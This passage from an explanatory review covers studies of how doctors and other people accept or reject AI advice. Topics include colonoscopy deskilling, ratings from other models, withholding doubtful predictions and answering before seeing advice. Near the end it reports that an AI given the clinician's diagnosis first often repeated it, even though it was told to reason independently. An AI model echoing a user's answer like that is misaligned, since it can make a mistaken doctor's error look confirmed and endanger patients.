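The AI helped the less experienced doctors while they had it, and neither group's performance changed significantly between the first period and the last. But the results don't rule out a loss of skill. For the experienced doctors, the margin of error runs from a fall of about five points to a rise of about two. The less experienced doctors were still learning, and the last period came on average well over a year after the first, so ordinary improvement could have hidden a loss. Some of them also did very few examinations in the last period.

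A three-year Japanese study by Okumura and colleagues found no decline either. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial about it, reports that doctors who were already good at finding adenomas improved even in examinations without AI, while weaker ones stayed about the same. The study took place at a single centre, and its team included developers of the AI system. The editorial also states that the Polish decline was greatest among less experienced doctors, but all 19 doctors in that study were highly experienced.

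Pedersen and colleagues think a difference in study design may explain why they found no loss. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days when Budzyń and colleagues measured their unaided detection, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it altogether. Doctors who switch back and forth may get used to waiting for the AI's marks, then return to searching for themselves once they stop using AI altogether.

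## Attempts to help experts catch more errors

Researchers have tried to help experts catch more of an AI's errors by adding ratings and explanations to its advice, withholding doubtful advice, and having people answer before they see it. As with the tutors and the chest X-ray readers, the test is the gap between the share of right advice people accept and the share of wrong advice they accept. A remedy that does not widen this gap may only change how willing people are to follow the AI, whether it is right or wrong.

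### Ratings from other AI models

In their second trial, from June 2026, Qazi and colleagues gave 72 AI-trained physicians suggestions from ChatGPT-5.1 that were wrong on three of six cases. Some physicians also got a nudge, which combined a benchmark accuracy figure with a traffic-light rating of the suggestion by three other models. The nudge raised scores by 7.6 percentage points. Wrong suggestions had lowered physicians' scores by 14 points in the group's first trial, so the gain was about half that loss, though the two trials used different models.

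The benchmark figure can only make a physician more or less wary in general, while the traffic light can point to a particular suggestion. The physicians got both together, so the trial cannot show which one helped. A higher score could come from rejecting more wrong suggestions, accepting more right ones, or both. It also does not show that the physicians used their medical knowledge better, since they could do well by distrusting every red light. Like the group's first trial, this one is too small to compare senior and junior physicians.

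The rating is least useful when the other models share the error. Suppose each of the three misses 20% of ChatGPT's mistakes. If their failures are independent, all three miss the same mistake less than 1% of the time (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.008), but if they always fail on the same cases, 20% of the mistakes get a green light. Planted errors are an easy test for such a system because other models have no particular tendency to repeat a mistake that a researcher wrote. Models are more likely to share natural errors, since they learn from much of the same text.

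In the experiments in *Does More Advice Help?* (2024), second opinions made participants less likely to follow an AI's advice when it was wrong, but also when it was right. The results were similar whether participants believed the opinions came from other people or from another AI model.

### Advice split by type of data

Agreement between AI outputs can persuade people even when it doesn't indicate whether the advice is right. Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, asked 240 people to judge whether used cars were reasonably priced or overpriced. All had experience of buying or evaluating used cars, but none was a professional dealer or appraiser. Everyone saw GPT-5.1's overall verdict, based on photographs and technical specifications. Some also saw separate verdicts, one based on the photographs alone and one on the specifications alone, and some saw written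 explanations.

GPT-5.1 made the errors itself, but the researchers chose the listings so that it was right on 75% of them. The last column of the table is the gap between the shares of right and wrong advice that participants accepted:

| What participants saw | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice rejected | Gap in acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall verdict | 67.8% | 43.8% | 12 points |
| Overall and separate verdicts | 72.1% | 36.3% | 8 points |
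| Overall verdict with explanation | 71.8% | 40.0% | 12 points |
| All verdicts with explanations | 77.4% | 35.4% | 13 points |

Participants who saw everything accepted more correct advice than those who saw only the overall verdict, but they were hardly better at telling correct advice from incorrect advice. They made more correct decisions (66.9% versus 61.8%) because they followed GPT-5.1 more often and it was usually right.

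The drop in rejecting wrong advice is less certain than the rise in accepting right advice. Acceptance of right advice clearly differed across the four groups (p = 0.0008), but rejection of wrong advice did not differ detectably (p = 0.218). A simple comparison of the first and last rows gives a p-value of about 0.06 for the fall from 43.8% to 35.4%. The evidence that the separate verdicts were responsible is stronger: they reduced the rejection of wrong advice from 41.9% to 35.8% (p = 0.04), averaged over the groups with and without explanations.

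This effect came from cases where the separate verdicts agreed. Showing the agreement raised acceptance of right advice from 70.8% to 80.0% but cut rejection of wrong advice from 37.5% to 25.0%. Showing disagreement changed almost nothing. GPT-5.1 was equally accurate in both kinds of case, so agreement was no reason to trust it more. All the verdicts came from the same model and could easily share a mistake. If physicians respond the same way when several models approve an answer, approval of a wrong answer could leave them worse off than no rating.

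Participants who knew more about cars were somewhat more likely to reject wrong advice (p = 0.025), though they may just have been less willing to take advice in general.

### Explanations that an expert can check

An explanation of how an AI reached its answer may be more useful to someone who can check it against what they already know. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from Columbia's biomedical informatics department, describes a diagnostic task in which medical students deferred to incorrect AI advice more than experienced doctors did. In the article, Xu suggests that experts evaluate an explanation against their knowledge, while less experienced people may be persuaded partly by the explanation itself. Experts also have to know how to read the explanation, which may be why heatmaps did little to help hospital clinicians.

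Solomon, Jalilian and colleagues (2024), in *2-Factor Retrieval for Improved Human-AI Decision Making in Radiology*, tried giving physicians something more familiar. Alongside the AI's diagnosis of a chest X-ray, they showed four other X-rays that physicians had recognised as examples of the same condition. A doctor could then check whether the patient's image looked like them. The 69 physicians each read 12 X-rays, three in each of four formats:

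| What physicians saw | Accuracy when the AI was right | Accuracy when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 45% | 24% |
| AI diagnosis | 64% | 27% |
| AI diagnosis and highlighted areas | 65% | 25% |
| AI diagnosis and four example X-rays | 69% | 27% |

The examples may have helped physicians accept correct diagnoses, though the five-point advantage over the diagnosis alone is well within the margin of error. They did not make physicians more accurate when the AI was wrong. With 14 possible answers, physicians could reject the AI's wrong diagnosis and still choose another wrong one, so these figures do not measure how often physicians rejected the AI's diagnosis.

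When the AI was wrong, physicians were about as accurate with it as without it, so Solomon and colleagues infer that the physicians fell back on their own expertise. But the AI erred on cases that physicians found very hard, so their accuracy had little room to fall. The margin of error is also about 15 points either way.

More experienced physicians did not clearly benefit more. When the AI was right and showed example X-rays, physicians with up to ten years of practice were right about 70% of the time, and those with 11 or more years about 65%. When the AI was wrong, both groups did about as well as they had without it. The more experienced group had only 24 physicians, and each saw an average of one wrong diagnosis in each format. Solomon and colleagues also write that non-radiologists were more vulnerable to wrong predictions than radiologists, but this is hard to reconcile with their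 finding that wrong predictions made little difference at any level of expertise.

### Withholding doubtful advice

A system able to identify its likely errors could withhold its predictions in those cases. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* with 259 clinicians, who chose treatments for written cases. As in the group's earlier study of biased predictions, the cases involved acute respiratory failure, and an AI model rated the same three diagnoses, each of which has a standard treatment.

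The clinicians first worked without AI. Then about half of them saw all the model's predictions. For the rest, the system withheld the wrong predictions and displayed a message that it was deferring to the clinician. The researchers used the patients' known diagnoses to decide which predictions to withhold, and they also withheld a few correct ones to imitate an imperfect system. A real system would have to estimate which of its predictions were wrong, so this setup is close to a best case.

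The table shows how often clinicians made the right treatment decision on conditions where the model was nearly always wrong. In each case they decided whether or not to treat, so their accuracy when they saw the model's predictions is close to the rate at which they rejected wrong advice.

| Clinicians | No AI | Wrong predictions shown | Wrong predictions withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone (259) | 62% | 50% | 55% |
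| Physicians (191) | 62% | 52% | 54% |
| Nurse practitioners and physician assistants (66) | 66% | 48% | 61% |
| Had used a decision-support tool in practice (78) | 61% | 52% | 61% |
| Had not (181) | 64% | 52% | 55% |

When the system withheld its wrong predictions, clinicians' diagnostic accuracy returned almost to its original level (63% without AI, 53% with wrong predictions and 62% with them withheld), but their treatment accuracy recovered only partly. Withholding prevented unnecessary treatment but not missed treatment. Clinicians failed to treat 31% of the conditions that needed treatment when working alone, 41% when they saw wrong predictions and 42% when the system withheld them. Missed diagnoses also rose, from 39% when clinicians worked alone to 46% when the system withheld predictions, but that increase was not statistically significant.

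When the system showed no prediction for a condition, clinicians may have taken this as a sign that the patient did not have it, even though they had to confirm beforehand that it did not mean this. They may also have focused on the conditions that still had a prediction. Jabbour and colleagues point out that missing a needed treatment may be worse for these patients than giving an unnecessary one.

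Withholding the wrong predictions did not make clinicians more reluctant to accept the right ones. Where the model was mostly right, clinicians' accuracy was 76% without AI, 81% when they saw all its predictions and 83% when the wrong ones were withheld.

The results by profession are some evidence that longer training protects people. Wrong predictions lowered treatment accuracy by 10 percentage points among physicians and 18 among nurse practitioners and physician assistants. For diagnoses, the losses were 6 and 23 points. The second group also gained more from withholding predictions, as we would expect if they were easier to mislead. However, only 35 of them saw the wrong predictions, and Jabbour and colleagues did not test these differences because the groups were too small.

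The effect of experience with decision-support tools is equally uncertain. Among clinicians who had used such tools, withholding restored accuracy, and missed treatments rose only slightly, from 35% when they worked alone to 37%. Among clinicians who had not used them, missed treatments rose from 30% to 43%. But those who had used the tools were also older and more likely to be physicians, so their familiarity with AI may not explain the difference.

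Withholding some advice could also make people more receptive to the rest. In the personal finance experiment by Wolczynski and colleagues, from October 2026, one version of the AI gave no advice on two randomly chosen decisions out of eight. On the last two decisions, where everyone got advice, this raised acceptance among self-rated experts from 38.2% to 53.3%. Among everyone else, acceptance fell from 73.4% to 68.1%, which could be chance. Withholding advice seems to have prevented the gradual decline in self-rated experts' acceptance.

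These experts were the 30% of participants who rated their financial skills most highly, and they were not necessarily skilled. When Wolczynski and colleagues measured skill by the accuracy of participants' first answers instead, it did not predict who would respond well to the silences. Since all the advice was sound, the experiment also cannot show whether silence helps anyone reject wrong advice. Silence could make experts more receptive to advice in general, and they may then accept more of the errors that the system fails to withhold.

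### Answering before seeing the advice

A person who has already reached an answer can compare it with the AI's, but may also be slow to give it up because they have committed to it.

Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, tested this with 19 veterinary radiologists, who had a median of nine years' experience. They looked for 33 possible findings in each of 40 X-rays of dogs. Eleven saw the AI's output from the start, and eight recorded their own answers first and could then revise them. These are the results for findings on which radiologists seldom disagree:

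| Order | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice rejected |
|---|---|---|
| AI shown from the start | 96% | 62% |
| Own answer first | 94% | 66% |

Those who answered first followed the AI slightly less whether it was right or wrong, and both differences could be due to chance. They changed only 70 of their 10,560 answers, which was about 5% of the answers that conflicted with the AI. Because the AI was right on 94% of all findings, even a small reluctance to accept its advice could cancel out the benefit of catching more errors. Overall accuracy was 90% for those who answered first and 91% for the others.

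*Designing AI-Based Work Processes* reports a more encouraging experiment, in which physicians thought aloud while diagnosing cases. Those who made a diagnosis before seeing the AI's advice were the most accurate, and they were better at telling right advice from wrong than those who saw the advice together with the case. They also processed the clinical information more thoroughly and engaged more with the AI's reasoning. The veterinary radiologists had less to engage with, because they saw only a verdict and a confidence score for each finding. Thinking aloud may also have led the physicians to reconsider their answers more carefully than they would at work.

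If the AI is given the doctor's answer first, its advice may no longer be independent. Everett, Bunning and colleagues, in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, tested a system that compared a clinician's assessment with the AI's and commented on the differences. Accuracy was 85% when the AI gave its opinion first, 82% when the clinician did and 75% with the usual resources, according to a summary of the trial. The three-point difference between the two orders is small for a trial of 70 clinicians.

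When the AI answered after the clinician, it often repeated what the clinician had written, even though it was instructed to reason independently. In a sample of 58 cases described in The Brighter Side of News' *Chatbots outperform doctors in diagnosing many diseases, study finds*, all three of the clinician's initial diagnoses matched the AI's in 48% of cases when the AI answered second and 3% when it answered first. A doctor who has made a mistake could take the AI's agreement as confirmation. To avoid that, a hospital could have doctors commit to an answer without showing it to the AI.

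Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, propose keeping everyone's answers independent. One person and an AI answer separately, and if they disagree, a second person who has not seen the AI's answer decides. The researchers simulated this with more than 41,000 human decisions from ten datasets, covering tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting fake videos. They compared it with giving one person the AI's advice:

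| Who settles a disagreement | Right AI answer accepted | Wrong AI answer rejected |
|---|---|---|
| The first person, after seeing the AI's advice | 34% | 80% |
| A second person, without seeing it | 71% | 47% |

People who saw the advice mostly stuck to their first answer. This protected them from the AI's errors, but they also missed many corrections. The second person had no earlier answer to defend, so the AI's answer, right or wrong, prevailed more often. Because the AI was right in 77% of cases, the method was about 4.5 percentage points more accurate than giving advice. Its main drawback is that 22% to 49% of cases, depending on the dataset, need a second person.

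In five of the datasets, Berger and colleagues also ranked people by unaided accuracy. The method was more accurate than giving people advice, by 8 points when the first person was in the bottom third and by 1.9 points when they were in the top third. It worked best when the second person was in the top third, which suggests that hospitals could save their most skilled readers for disagreements. The simulation probably somewhat overstates the benefit of a skilled second person, because it used the same answers that determined the rankings.

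The method works poorly when the AI is usually wrong. Compared with advice, it gains 37 right answers in every 100 disagreements where the AI is right and loses 33 in every 100 where it is wrong, so it produces more right answers overall only if the AI is right in at least 47% of disagreements. The BCG brand case falls below that threshold. If GPT-4 had always chosen a wrong brand, the final answer would have been right only when two consultants both got it right, or about 71% of the time (0.845 × 0.845). That is about as accurate as the consultants who used GPT-4 without the prompting overview, and well below the 84.5% who were right without AI.
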